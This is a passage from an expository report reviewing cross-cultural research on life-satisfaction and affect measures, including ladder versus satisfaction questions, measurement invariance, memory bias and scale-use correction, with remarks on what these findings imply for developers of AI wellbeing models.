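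Question order does not explain the pattern in any simple way either. The Flourishing Study asked the satisfaction question shortly after the ladder question, and interviewers told people to keep the ladder in mind while answering. Gallup asked the two questions at opposite ends of its interview. The rankings from the two questions agree much less in the Flourishing Study than in Gallup's data, although the placement of the questions would suggest the opposite.

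Some countries score much higher on satisfaction than on the ladder. In the Flourishing Study, Egypt ranks near the top for satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, with averages 2.7 points apart. In Bangladesh, average satisfaction in the World Values Survey is 3.1 points higher than Gallup's average on the ladder. The gap is 2.4 points in China and 2.2 in Colombia, but at most 0.1 in Canada and the United States. Researchers who tested the questions only in those last two countries would have concluded that they were interchangeable.

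The answers of individual Egyptians are even stranger. Whichever step of the ladder people chose, their most common satisfaction score was 10. Whatever satisfaction score they gave, unless it was 0, their most common step was 5. In Tanzania, people who chose step 5 were about equally likely to give a satisfaction score of 0, 5 or 10. If both questions measured the same underlying wellbeing reasonably well, a person's two answers would be much closer together, as they are in Japan and Argentina. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* raises the possibility that some people answer almost at random. In a country where many do, collecting more answers would make the average more precise, but it would still measure wellbeing poorly.

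### What the ladder brings to mind

In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) asked 1,581 UK adults, recruited online, to answer one of five versions of the question. One was the original ladder. Another dropped the ladder but kept the rest of the wording, and a third also dropped the words "bottom" and "top". The last two asked about the happiest or the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. Participants then wrote short descriptions of what the ends of the scale meant to them.

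When people described the top of the original ladder, 17.3% of their words were in standard dictionaries of power and money words. The share was 6.0 percentage points lower without the ladder, and 10.3 points lower when the words "bottom" and "top" were also removed. In the harmony version, it was about 5%. The dictionaries are crude, since they count "own" and "allow" as power words, but two other text-analysis methods gave similar results. Without the ladder, people still mentioned money but wrote more about security than about being rich. Where people placed themselves in society was also more closely related to their scores on the original ladder than to their scores on the other versions.

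The researchers also asked which level people would like to be at. Fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder chose 10, although the question defines 10 as the best possible life "for you". The average preferred level was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. Perhaps some people took the top to mean great wealth or status and did not want it. If so, an AI system that tried to move everyone to step 10 would push many people past the level they wanted.

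Nilsson and colleagues randomly assigned people to the first two versions in one round of data collection and to the other three a month later. The comparison between the original and the version without a ladder is therefore the least confounded, and it also showed smaller differences. All the participants lived in the UK, so the experiment does not show whether the ladder suggests wealth more strongly in some countries than in others. If the ladder suggests wealth equally strongly everywhere, this effect could not produce a gap between countries, though it would still tilt every country's target towards status.

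Before the Flourishing Study began, interviewers telephoned people in all 22 countries, read them draft questions and asked, "In your own words, what is this question asking?" The analysis of 116 of these interviews, in 19 languages, covers five questions, including whether people feel that what they do is worthwhile and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. At least 90% of people had no great difficulty with any of the five, and each question had a common core of meaning. People almost everywhere understood the question about giving up happiness to be about sacrifice. But in Egypt, answers to that question varied so much that the analysts could not agree on a shared reading. In Kenya, some people took "worthwhile" to suggest satisfaction or contentment, while another person took it to suggest benefiting others.

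These interviews are useful for finding bad translations. But with about five people per country, they cannot show how common an interpretation is, and differences between countries may only be differences between a few individuals. The five questions also did not include the ladder or the satisfaction question, so the interviews do not explain Egypt's puzzling answers.

Asking people to explain their scores also has limits. In *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, people often gave no detailed reason for their life satisfaction, particularly when they were satisfied. Health and, to a lesser extent, social life were common themes in all three societies. Someone who says they are happy "just because" may have answered well, but researchers then cannot check whether that person had the same things in mind as someone elsewhere.

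### How satisfied people want to be

Even if everyone understood the question in the same way, they might not all want the highest score. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue that maximizing happiness is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They combined their own data on 12,819 people in 49 countries with an earlier dataset of 7,167 people in 41 countries. Participants filled in the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice, once for themselves and once as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would.

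In the larger dataset, 97% of people put the ideal level of happiness at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% put it at the maximum. Around 85% of people in Germany and Iceland thought the ideal person would be at least "very happy", while at least 70% in Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan set the ideal below that. Across the 66 countries in the two datasets, ideals were higher in societies that were more WEIRD (a correlation of .56), and the relationship was almost as strong among countries with similar actual satisfaction.

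Krys and colleagues describe the difference between Northwestern Europe and the rest of the world as 1.93 standard deviations of country averages, which vary much less than individual answers do. The difference is 0.94 points on a 9-point scale, or only about half a standard deviation of individual answers. That is large enough to matter, but answers from the two groups overlap a great deal.

People could also read the instruction in different ways. A perfect person might be one who is delighted with life, or one who is never complacent and always tries to improve. The Satisfaction With Life Scale would give the second kind of person a low score. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people described what they would like to be or what they felt they ought to be. Some of the country averages suggest that these differences in interpretation matter. Australians set the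 ideal at 5.47, barely above Bhutan's 5.37 and below Ghana's 5.81, although Australia is a clear example of a WEIRD country. Australians seem unlikely to want so much less satisfaction than the British, whose average was 7.40. Many Australians probably read the instruction differently.

If ideals differ, a low score doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. Krys and colleagues give the example of Japanese students, who reported lower life satisfaction than students elsewhere, though still above the midpoint of the scale. The OECD told Japan's government to address the problem without considering that Japanese people might aim for less satisfaction.

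Measuring how close people are to their own ideal instead would respect their values. But in the same data, ideals were lower in countries with a history of more infectious disease and a higher risk of natural disasters. If hardship teaches people to expect less, a target based on this measure would count their low expectations as a benefit. A developer would have to decide which low ideals express a considered view of life and which express resignation, and the ratings don't distinguish them.

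More direct evidence that satisfaction leaves something out comes from a study of 132 countries by Oishi and Diener, cited by Krys and colleagues. People in more satisfied countries were less likely to report that their lives had meaning (a correlation of −.33). If meaning is part of wellbeing, ranking countries by satisfaction alone places some too low. The correlation is across countries, so it does not imply that satisfied individuals find their lives less meaningful.

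### Family and interdependent happiness

The Satisfaction With Life Scale covers only the respondent's own life. Hitokoto and Uchida developed the nine-item Interdependent Happiness Scale in Japan to measure a more social kind of happiness. According to *Happiness around the world*, it has three components: getting on well with others who are happy too, a quiet life without disruption, and being about as successful as everyone else. For one item, respondents judge whether "you and those around you are happy". Someone who is content to be ordinary could score high on this scale but low on the Satisfaction With Life item "The conditions of my life are excellent".

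In *Family First*, Krys, Yeung and colleagues (2023) used both scales to compare personal and family happiness in the same 49-country dataset, in which participants also rated how an ideal family would answer. The researchers subtracted each participant's rating of the ideal person from that participant's rating of the ideal family. This removes the effect of a habit of giving high or low numbers, provided the habit affects both ratings equally.

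On the satisfaction scale, people set a higher ideal for the family than for the individual in 48 of the 49 countries. The exception was Ghana, where the two were almost equal. The difference was small, averaging 0.24 points on the 9-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. It was largest in Taiwan, at 0.48 standard deviations. Differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people, and a country's overall level of individualism did not predict the result. Family happiness mattered somewhat more in societies where people cannot easily leave old relationships and form new ones, but the researchers had data on this for only 22 countries.

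So a preference for family happiness extends beyond the East, and *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* warns against dividing the world into Western and non-Western ideas of the self. A target based only on personal satisfaction would leave out something people almost everywhere value. But because the preference is so similar across countries, it can explain very little of the gap between their scores.

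The choice of scale makes a bigger difference. In the country averages that Krys and colleagues report, Germany's ideal for personal life satisfaction is 2.59 points higher than Japan's (7.91 versus 5.32). On the interdependent scale, the gap is 1.64 points (7.58 versus 5.94). Answers vary less on that scale, but the gap also shrinks when measured in standard deviations, from about 1.4 to 1.0. Part of the apparent Japanese preference for less happiness seems to be a preference for a different kind of happiness, though German students set the higher ideal on both scales.

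These samples were small and young. The German sample had 106 people and the Japanese sample 197, and on average 83% of participants were students, who may think about family differently once they have children or ageing parents to look after. People's ratings of an ideal level also don't show what they would give up to reach it. Someone can think families should be slightly happier than individuals and still refuse to sacrifice their own happiness for their family's.

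### High satisfaction with little money

No country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 on the ladder in the 2022 World Happiness Report. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues found much higher scores among people with far less money. Researchers interviewed 2,966 people in person at 19 sites on five continents, mostly in Indigenous communities that live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. They had chosen the sites to study local knowledge of climate change, so they were not looking for unusually happy places.

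Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, though most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person. The income estimates are rough. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study, so the researchers inferred incomes from the market value of possessions such as phones and cooking pots. Average satisfaction was 8.6 in Guatemala's western highlands and 8.4 along the Juruá River in Brazil, but only 5.1 in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, so poverty evidently does not guarantee satisfaction.

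Galbraith and colleagues asked about satisfaction while Gallup asked about the ladder, which makes the difference between their results less striking. Galbraith and colleagues calculate that satisfaction scores in the latest World Values Survey average 1.0 point higher than Gallup's ladder scores for the same countries, and earlier research found larger differences at low incomes. Subtracting 1 point from 6.8 gives 5.8, not far above Gallup's figures for poor countries. The 3.1-point gap between the two questions in Bangladesh would more than cover the difference from Gallup's figures. But wording alone can't easily explain the sites with averages above 8, unless the gap between the questions is as large there as in Bangladesh.

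Household wealth explained about 5% of the variation in satisfaction between individuals, while wealth and village together explained 35%. The researchers suggest that social support, trust and closeness to nature may account for high satisfaction. That is plausible, but a single research partner ran the interviews at each site, using a local translation and sometimes adding explanations. Differences between places therefore include differences in how people understood the question. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of satisfying or unsatisfying experiences, scores averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only four such sites the test could easily have missed a real effect. In Kumbungu, Ghana, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so most of the 174 people must have given nearly the same answer, although their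 lives are unlikely to have been that similar.

The survey shows that it is unsafe to train a model to infer low satisfaction from low income everywhere. Such a model would have learned from places where people need money for almost everything, and it might badly misjudge satisfaction in a community that grows its own food. It is harder to tell whether people in these communities are as well off as their scores suggest, because the scores may not reflect illness or early death that people have come to regard as normal.

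### Whether the same conditions matter everywhere

Many economists reply that cultures differ less than all this suggests, because the same broad conditions predict life evaluations in most countries. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* describes two influential findings of this kind. In 2010, Helliwell and colleagues found that life circumstances and life evaluations were related in similar ways in different regions of the world. In 2015, OECD researchers concluded that culture played a limited role in explaining differences between countries, compared with objective circumstances. If people in Peru and Poland both become less satisfied when they lose a job or a partner, they presumably have something similar in mind when they rate their lives.

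*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* uses data from the Flourishing Study to estimate how 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, relate to people's answers in each of the 22 countries. It makes separate estimates for the ladder and for satisfaction, which gives 330 pairs. Most pairs agree closely, even in Egypt, where the two averages are far apart. The one strong exception is the effect of gender in Tanzania. Unemployment goes with much lower scores on both questions nearly everywhere, and the difference is far larger than the effect of doubling income, which is typically about a third of a point.

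This is good evidence that the two questions lead to similar conclusions about what goes with a satisfying life within a given country. But many of the estimates vary widely between countries. This variation could reflect differences in people's circumstances rather than in how they understand the question. For example, losing a job is worse where there is no unemployment benefit.

The reply also does little to support comparisons of averages. If everyone in a country added 2 points to every answer, all these estimates would stay the same, but the country's average would be 2 points too high. Loadings may differ too, so a weak link with income could mean either that income matters little or that people's answers change only slightly when their wellbeing changes.

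Comparing countries rather than individuals may not solve this, because how well national income and other conditions predict average scores depends on the question. Galbraith and colleagues found a very strong relationship between national income and Gallup's ladder scores, but no significant relationship between income and satisfaction in the latest World Values Survey, which covers fewer countries. People in richer countries also tend to consider a higher level of satisfaction ideal. Some of the apparent effect of income could therefore come from how people there think about satisfaction and how readily they report it.

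Predicting satisfaction also cannot show whether people value something else. Suppose that caring for an elderly parent lowers a daughter's satisfaction, but she thinks it is the right way to live and would not give it up. A model trained on satisfaction would learn that caring is bad for her, and finding the same pattern in all 22 countries would only strengthen that conclusion. The universalist reply is most useful to a developer who wants to know which changes, such as finding work, usually make people more satisfied. It is much less useful for deciding which country's people are worse off, or whether satisfaction is what they most want.

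## Whether reports of feelings can be compared across cultures

Mood trackers mostly ask people how they feel, not how satisfied they are with their lives. Life-satisfaction scales fail the strictest invariance tests, but that doesn't settle whether mood-tracker data are comparable across cultures. People everywhere may find it easier to answer questions about feelings in the same way, because they can report feeling sad last week without deciding what an excellent life would be. But they still have to decide how much sadness counts, and their answers are comparable only if "sad" means much the same thing in every language.

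### Thresholds in the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey provides some of the best data, because its interviewers question random samples of people aged 15 and over in their own countries. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* (Sortheix and Weber, 2023) analysed two rounds of the survey, from 2006–07 and 2012–13, each with about 45,000 to 55,000 respondents in 24 to 29 countries. Respondents said how much of the time in the past week they had felt, for example, happy or lonely. They chose one of four answers, and the two highest were "all or almost all of the time" and "most of the time".

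A straight line from latent wellbeing to score is a poor approximation when there are only four possible answers. Sortheix and Weber instead assumed that a continuous level of feeling lies behind each answer, and that the answer changes when this level crosses one of three thresholds. Suppose sadness runs from 0 to 10, and the thresholds are 2, 5 and 8 in one country but 2, 5 and 9 in another. Someone whose sadness is 8.5 will answer "all or almost all of the time" in the first country and "most of the time" in the second. If many people are that sad, the second country will look less sad than the first even when it is not.

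The positive scale had three items: being happy, enjoying life and having a lot of energy. Their thresholds and loadings were the same in every country. The negative scale had five items: feeling depressed, lonely, sad or anxious, and being unable to get going. Their thresholds and loadings were also the same, except that the top threshold of some items differed in Russia, and one loading differed in Denmark in both rounds and in Finland in the first round.

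Intercepts were only partly invariant. Sortheix and Weber had to let about a fifth of them differ on each scale (33 of 159 on the positive scale and 60 of 265 on the negative). The positive scale's partial model still fitted almost as well as the model that held only thresholds and loadings equal. Its comparative fit index was .007 lower, within the usual limit of .010, whereas the drop for Swami and colleagues' partial model of life satisfaction exceeded that limit. Affect may therefore be somewhat easier to compare than life satisfaction, although European countries are also more alike than the 65 nations in the life satisfaction study.

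With four answers, the threshold test checks only whether the gaps between thresholds are in the same proportion in each country. This supports a weaker conclusion than Sortheix and Weber's, which is that people in almost all these countries use the answer categories in similar ways. If the second country's thresholds were 3, 6 and 9, people there would need to be sadder before choosing each higher answer, but the model could fit this uniform shift by changing the intercept.

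The corrections change country rankings modestly. Rankings based on raw averages correlated between 0.89 and 0.96 with rankings based on the partial models, so raw scores separate the top from the bottom but can put countries with similar scores in the wrong order. Rankings also depend on the choice of method, since an earlier analysis by Raudenská produced a different ranking from the same three positive items in the same survey. Comparing a country with itself over time is safer, because all the intercepts stayed the same between rounds in 16 of 21 countries for positive affect and 18 of 22 for negative affect.

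These are probability samples, so self-selection is much less of a concern than in data from an app. But they come from Europe and nearby countries, so they cannot show whether the same questions work in Kenya or Indonesia.

### Feeling words in 13 and 32 countries

Researchers have tested the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE) much more widely. Diener and colleagues designed it partly to overcome weaknesses of the PANAS. Respondents rate how often they have had each of 12 feelings in the past four weeks, from 1 ("very rarely or never") to 5 ("very often or always"). Half of the words are general, such as "good" and "unpleasant", and half name particular emotions, such as "joyful" and "angry".

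Jovanović and colleagues (2022) gave the scale to 12,635 adults in 13 countries, including China, Colombia, India, Japan and the United States. All six positive words passed the test of equal loadings and thresholds. Of the negative words, "negative", "bad" and "unpleasant" passed, but "sad", "afraid" and "angry" did not. They could compare countries on negative affect only after letting those three words vary between countries.

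Most of these were convenience samples, and their makeup varied widely. The German participants were 77% female with an average age of 26, while the Chinese participants were 55% female with an average age of 40. China was the only country where researchers collected answers by telephone, and its participants reported some of the lowest negative affect. People tend to report higher wellbeing to a phone interviewer than in a web survey, so the method may explain part of that result.

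Jovanović, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Positive and Negative Emotional Experiences in Adolescents across 32 Countries*, repeated the exercise with 17,489 people aged 14 to 19. They dropped Macau, where the answers did not fit the expected pattern of one positive and one negative factor. Loadings were mostly equal across the other 31 countries, but intercepts were not. The researchers then used the alignment method to find which words differed and in which countries.

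| Word | Countries where the loading differed | Countries where the intercept differed |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0 | 0 |
| Joyful | 0 | 7 |
| Pleasant | 2 | 3 |
| Good | 8 | 2 |
| Positive | 1 | 8 |
| Contented | 4 | 8 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Unpleasant | 1 | 1 |
| Sad | 0 | 5 |
| Afraid | 2 | 9 |
| Angry | 2 | 8 |

Only "happy", "negative" and "bad" worked the same way everywhere. The loading of "good" varied the most, which is a problem for mood trackers because many of them rely on people's reports of how good they feel.

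Overall, 9.5% of the SPANE's loadings and intercepts differed. The share for the Satisfaction With Life Scale in the 65-nation study was between 23% and 31%, so the SPANE seems more comparable across cultures. Part of the gap may be due to the SPANE's smaller national samples, which make differences harder to detect.

Jovanović, Adams and colleagues accept comparisons of national averages on this basis, but some of those averages are puzzling. Dutch adolescents were among the lowest on both positive and negative affect, and Indonesian adolescents were among the highest on both. Dutch adolescents may lead more even emotional lives, or they may report every feeling as less frequent. A test that looks for odd items cannot rule out the second explanation.

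### Whether happy people are less sad

Even where each scale works, the correlation between positive and negative affect differs sharply between countries. Among the adults, it was −.82 in Germany and −.11 in India. Among the adolescents, it ranged from −.75 in Croatia to .20 in Bangladesh, and it was almost exactly zero in Japan. Adolescents who were happy more often tended to be sad much less often in Croatia, but slightly more often in Bangladesh.

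This matters to a developer who wants a single number for affect, which is commonly calculated by subtracting negative affect from positive affect. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ). That is 1.91 with the German correlation and 1.49 with the Indian one. Emotional wellbeing would therefore look more unequal in Germany even if positive and negative affect each varied by the same amount in both countries. A model that learned from German data to infer that happy people aren't sad would also make many mistakes in India.

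Jovanović and colleagues attribute the pattern to dialectical thinking, the view, more common in many Asian countries, that opposite feelings can coexist. They may well be right, but a habit of choosing high numbers for every item would also raise the correlation. The words used in the questionnaire also affect it. On the SPANE, the correlation among adolescents was −.54 in Colombia and −.44 in Peru. In Ecuador, which lies between them, it was −.04 among young adults on the PANAS. The samples differ in age, but it seems unlikely that people in neighbouring countries think about emotions so differently.

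### The word "alert" in Ecuador

The Ecuadorian study also shows that a translated item may not measure what the original was meant to measure. Parra-Gaete, Vinueza-Cabezas and Bourgeat-Salazar (2025), in *Measurement invariance and differential item functioning*, gave the Spanish PANAS to 918 young adults recruited mainly through social media. "Alert", one of the ten positive words, is meant to suggest energy and attention. In Ecuador, *alerta* was linked to both the positive and the negative factor, so the researchers removed it.

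The researchers suggest that *alerta* has come to mean being on guard. Ecuador used to be one of the safest countries in Latin America and is now one of the most violent, and people who expect to be robbed are alert in an unpleasant way. The researchers did not ask anyone what the word meant to them, so this is a hypothesis. It is supported by earlier Ecuadorian research, in which *alerta* had the weakest link to positive affect, and by studies elsewhere that have connected the word with symptoms of distress.

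Suppose that in one country the average rating of "alert" rises by 0.6 points with each unit of positive affect and does not depend on negative affect. In another, it rises by 0.3 points with each unit of positive affect and by 0.4 with each unit of negative affect. If a crime wave raises average negative affect in the second country by one unit and leaves positive affect unchanged, the average rating of "alert" rises by 0.4. This raises the positive score by 0.04 on a ten-word scale, or by 0.13 in an app with only three positive words. The error is small, but it makes people appear to feel better as they become more frightened.

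Translators often check their work by having someone else translate it back into the original language. That check would miss the problem with *alerta*, because it translates back as "alert". Replacing it with *despierto* ("awake") might help, but Parra-Gaete and colleagues want interviews before anyone settles on a substitute.

Adu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the PANAS in *Rasch Analysis and Interval‐Level Scaling of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule*, using data from 250 people each in Germany, Ghana, India and New Zealand. In a Rasch model, a person's answer to an item depends on the gap between their level of the feeling and the level it takes to endorse that item. Adu found no sign that people with the same level of affect answered differently depending on their country.

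Neither list of words fitted the model at first, so Adu merged related items into bundles before reporting the comparison of countries. One bundle contains "interested", "alert", "proud" and "determined". If Ghanaians endorse "proud" more readily and "alert" less readily than Germans with the same positive affect, the two differences can cancel inside the bundle. The participants in Ghana, India and New Zealand all answered in English, so the study provides little evidence about translation. Adu recruited the Ghanaians and Indians through personal networks, and people there who answer surveys in English are probably not typical of either country.

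Adu's analysis shows another problem with adding up raw scores. When the scores are converted to a scale with equal units, an increase in the positive affect total from 10 to 15 equals 9.3 points, while an increase from 15 to 20 equals only 4.3. A developer who treats the two increases as equal will underrate improvements for people with the least positive affect.

### Emotion words without exact equivalents

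According to research that Jovanović's team cites, dictionaries in Germany, Italy, Japan, Portugal and Turkey include luck or good fortune in their definitions of happiness, while those in the United States, Spain and India describe only an inner state. Yet the later study, which included all of these countries except the United States, found that "happy" worked alike among adolescents across them. The different definitions may therefore matter little when people are simply asked how often they have felt happy.

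People in different cultures also group emotions differently. In *Emotions across Cultures and Methods*, Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2004) report Menon and Shweder's finding that North Americans consider shame similar to anger because both are unpleasant. Indians are more likely to see shame as closer to happiness than to anger, because anger drives people apart. "Ashamed" is one of the ten negative words on the PANAS, so a high score for it may not indicate equally poor wellbeing in both places.

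A questionnaire translated from English may also leave out emotions that English has no word for. Scollon and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding local emotion terms to their questionnaires in India and Japan, and found that the additions did not substantially change their conclusions about how the groups compared. This is reassuring for broad measures of pleasant and unpleasant feeling, though all the participants were university students, and those in India answered in English.

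### Excitement and calm

The pleasant feelings people want, which psychologists call ideal affect, also differ across cultures. *Misremembering Solitude* (Lay, Ho and colleagues, 2024) summarises work on this by Tsai, Knutson and Fung. East Asians have a stronger preference than European Americans for calm and other quiet pleasant states, and a weaker one for excitement and other energetic pleasant states.

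Jovanović and colleagues consider the PANAS a questionable choice for comparing cultures because its positive words describe energetic states better than quiet ones. If calm weeks are more common in Japan and excited ones in the United States, Americans will seem to feel better even if every word on the list is invariant. Invariance tests would not detect this problem because they cover only the words on the list.

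Researchers can make this problem worse when they try to pass the tests. The European Social Survey asked how often people "felt calm and peaceful", but Sortheix and Weber dropped that item because it was related to both positive and negative affect and made the model harder to estimate. The remaining scale is easier to compare across countries but omits the kind of good feeling that many East Asians prefer. The SPANE covers quieter pleasure with "contented", one of the words that varied most between countries among adolescents.

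People who value calm do not necessarily feel more of it. If they don't, omitting calm from a survey will distort comparisons less. With a slider from "very bad" to "very good", like the one in Killingsworth's data, researchers don't have to choose whether to ask about excitement or calm, but they also cannot tell which of the two a high score reflects.

### Remembered feelings

The ESS and the SPANE ask about the past week or month, so people have to remember how they felt. For longer periods, they seem to rely on general beliefs, such as "I am a happy person", rather than adding up individual moments. Scollon and colleagues cite experiments by Robinson and Clore in which people judged their emotions over the past year as quickly as those over the past hour. If these general beliefs differ between cultures, remembered feelings can differ even where momentary feelings do not.

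Some evidence suggests that differences between cultural groups can depend on whether people report their feelings at the time or from memory. *Culture and Memory for Emotional Experiences*, a dissertation, compared European Americans and Asian Americans using imagined scenarios, daily diaries and experience sampling. The groups did not differ in the wellbeing they reported at the time, but European Americans reported more in retrospect. Lay and colleagues describe a similar result from Oishi (2002), apparently part of the same line of research, in which European American students exaggerated their past positive feelings and Asian students did not. An app that collected weekly summaries would have recorded a gap between the groups, while one that prompted people at random times would not have.

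In *The Value-Congruence Model of Memory for Emotional Experiences*, Oishi, Schimmack and colleagues (2007) offer the explanation that people remember emotional events better when the events fit their values. In their first experiment, students read 20 short scenarios based on events that either American or Japanese students had described, and said which emotions they would feel in each. A week later, they estimated how often they had chosen each emotion. For positive emotions, European Americans' average error was about half that of Asian Americans in the American scenarios (3.26 against 6.42), but Asian Americans had the smaller error in the Japanese scenarios (3.71 against 6.88).

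Only 55 students completed both sessions. In a second experiment, with 62 students, European Americans were again more accurate about the American scenarios, but the two groups did equally well on the Japanese ones. All the participants lived in the United States, so the experiments are better evidence that values affect memory than of the size of the effect between countries.

Scollon and colleagues compared more distant groups, using 416 students who were Japanese, Indian, European American, Asian American or Hispanic American. The students first rated their emotions over the past month, then answered five prompts a day for a week, and finally recalled how they had felt during that week. In all five groups, the initial ratings predicted what students remembered, even after the researchers accounted for their reports during the week, so memory was biased in all of them. But the groups also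 differed in their momentary reports, and all three methods put them in much the same order.

These results are compatible. Memory may create most of a small gap, such as the one between European Americans and Asian Americans at a single university, but only add to or reduce a larger one, such as a gap between students in different countries. Mixing momentary reports with remembered ones can therefore distort comparisons. If a developer compared momentary reports from Japan with weekly summaries from the United States, the average difference would include American memory bias, which the developer couldn't detect from the scores.

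The size of the bias can also depend on the situation people are recalling. Lay and colleagues asked 160 people in the UK and 159 in Hong Kong how they felt five times a day for a week, then asked them to recall those feelings. People who defined themselves more through their relationships exaggerated how lonely and how energetic they had felt when alone. A single correction for each country would miss these errors, which depend on how much time people spend alone and how they see themselves.

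### Momentary reports

Experience sampling avoids most errors of memory, but no one seems to have published a test of whether its affect items are invariant across countries. All the invariance results above come from questionnaires about the past week, the past month or how people feel in general, so they may not apply to prompts about the present moment.

The closest studies did not test whether reports of feelings can be compared across cultures. In *Affective structure, measurement invariance, and reliability across different experience sampling protocols*, researchers randomly assigned 163 people to answer three, six or nine prompts a day, each with 30 or 60 questions. They tested whether affect items worked the same way across these protocols, not across countries. *Psychometric Properties of the Korean Version of the PsyMate Scale* reports that a translated set of momentary mood items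 formed one positive and one negative factor, as in an earlier evaluation. This suggests that the structure may be the same, but the researchers analysed only the Korean answers and did not test whether loadings or intercepts were equal across cultures.

A proper test would have to separate differences in how nervous people generally are from changes in how nervous each person is from moment to moment. Ratings of "nervous" might identify anxious people equally well in two countries, yet in one of them also rise during pleasant excitement. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* pooled the two kinds of variation even within a single sample, which its authors acknowledge as a limitation.

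Researchers would also need several items per prompt and many participants in each country. Scollon and colleagues asked about eight emotions at a time, but their groups had between 33 and 160 students, probably too few for the test. Commercial apps have far more users, but researchers cannot run the test on data from apps that ask only one question about mood.

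## Differences in how people use the answer scale

Invariance tests miss habits that shift all of a person's answers alike, but researchers can look for these habits by having everyone rate the same thing. If two people rate the darkness of the same grey circle, one at 40 out of 100 and the other at 60, they probably differ in scale use, which is how a person turns a given level of something into a number. They may differ in the same way when they rate their lives.

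### Calibration questions

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, turned this idea into a method. They asked 18 calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone. In nine visual questions, participants judged how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was or how large a region of an imaginary continent was. In the other nine, they rated described situations, such as having a certain ability to remember things, as if these were part of their own lives. Participants answered the calibration questions and 33 questions about their actual wellbeing on the same slider, from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

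The method again uses r = a + b × w + noise, but a and b now describe a person instead of a country. The shift, a, raises or lowers all of someone's answers, and the stretch, b, spreads them out or squeezes them together. The variable w is the number that the average participant would give for the same level of wellbeing.

To estimate a and b, the researchers first average everyone's ratings of each calibration question. They then plot one person's ratings against those averages and fit a straight line. Its intercept estimates a and its slope estimates b. Suppose the average ratings of three circles are 30, 50 and 70. Clara rates them 40, 60 and 80, so her a is 10 and her b is 1. David rates them 40, 50 and 60, so his a is 25 and his b is 0.5. A flat line like David's has a high intercept even if he rarely gives high answers, so the last step is to measure the shift at about 60, near the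 middle of people's answers, instead of at 0. At 60, Clara is 10 points above the average participant and David is 5 points below.

Suppose Clara rates her mood at 72 and David rates his at 64. On the average participant's scale, Clara's mood is (72 − 10)/1 = 62 and David's is (64 − 25)/0.5 = 78. Clara's raw answer is 8 points higher than David's, but her corrected answer is 16 points lower.

Real data are too noisy to correct each person's answer this way. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated b was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Dividing by an estimated b near zero would give absurd results. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and differences between groups. To correct a difference, they estimate how each participant would rate a level of wellbeing that the average participant would rate at the population's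 mean. They then subtract this estimate from the participant's actual answer.

In their results for anxiety, correcting for scale use narrowed some gaps and widened others. Participants rated how free from anxiety they felt, and the average was 54. Married people scored 4.7 points higher than otherwise similar unmarried people. But the calibration questions showed that married people would give a rating 1.6 points higher to anything the average participant would rate at 54. Subtracting this leaves a gap of 3.1 points, so about a third of the apparent advantage came from scale use. The link between attending religious services and freedom from anxiety fell by half, from 1.8 points to 0.9 for each step up in attendance. The age gap grew. Each extra ten years of age went with 3.6 points less anxiety before the correction and 4.2 after it.

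Married people's advantage in life satisfaction changed much less, falling from 9.7 points to 8.9, because the groups differed less in how they rated things near 67, the average for life satisfaction, than near 54. A correction that works for one question may therefore be wrong for another whose answers are typically higher or lower.

The shift varied between individual participants with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. Characteristics such as age, income and education explained only 7% of the variation in the shift and 14% in the stretch, so most differences in scale use were between people within the same group. Many of these differences will cancel out in a group's average, but they are a bigger problem for a system that has to find the individuals who are worst off.

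Differences in scale use also make wellbeing look more unequal than it is. Correcting for scale use and for random error in people's answers reduced the variance of life satisfaction from 662 to 274, but scale use accounts for only about a fifth of that reduction.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that people rank levels of wellbeing in the same order and that their use of the scale differs only by a shift and a stretch. It also assumes that everyone rates the same thing when they answer a calibration question, and that people use the scale for their own wellbeing as they do, on average, for the calibration questions. Finally, it assumes that errors in people's answers are unrelated to their wellbeing or characteristics.

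It is hard to satisfy all of these at once. A grey circle is the same for everyone, apart from differences in eyesight and screens, but people may not rate circles as they rate their lives. Described situations are closer to the subject, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives, so that a happy person imagines a better situation. Participants' ratings of visual questions correlated only weakly with ratings of their own wellbeing (0.12). The correlation was much stronger for described situations (0.39), but it is unclear how much of it reflects scale use and how much reflects people projecting their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so a general correction leaves much of it uncorrected.

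The correction was also tested on height and weight, which can be measured objectively. Participants gave their height in feet and inches and also rated it on the slider. If the two matched perfectly, a difference of one standard deviation in reported height would go with a difference of one standard deviation in the rating. The actual figure was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after it, and for weight it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of the improvement comes from removing random error, but the correction clearly brings the ratings closer to the reported values. It is uncertain whether it does the same for life satisfaction, which has no objective measure to compare the ratings with.

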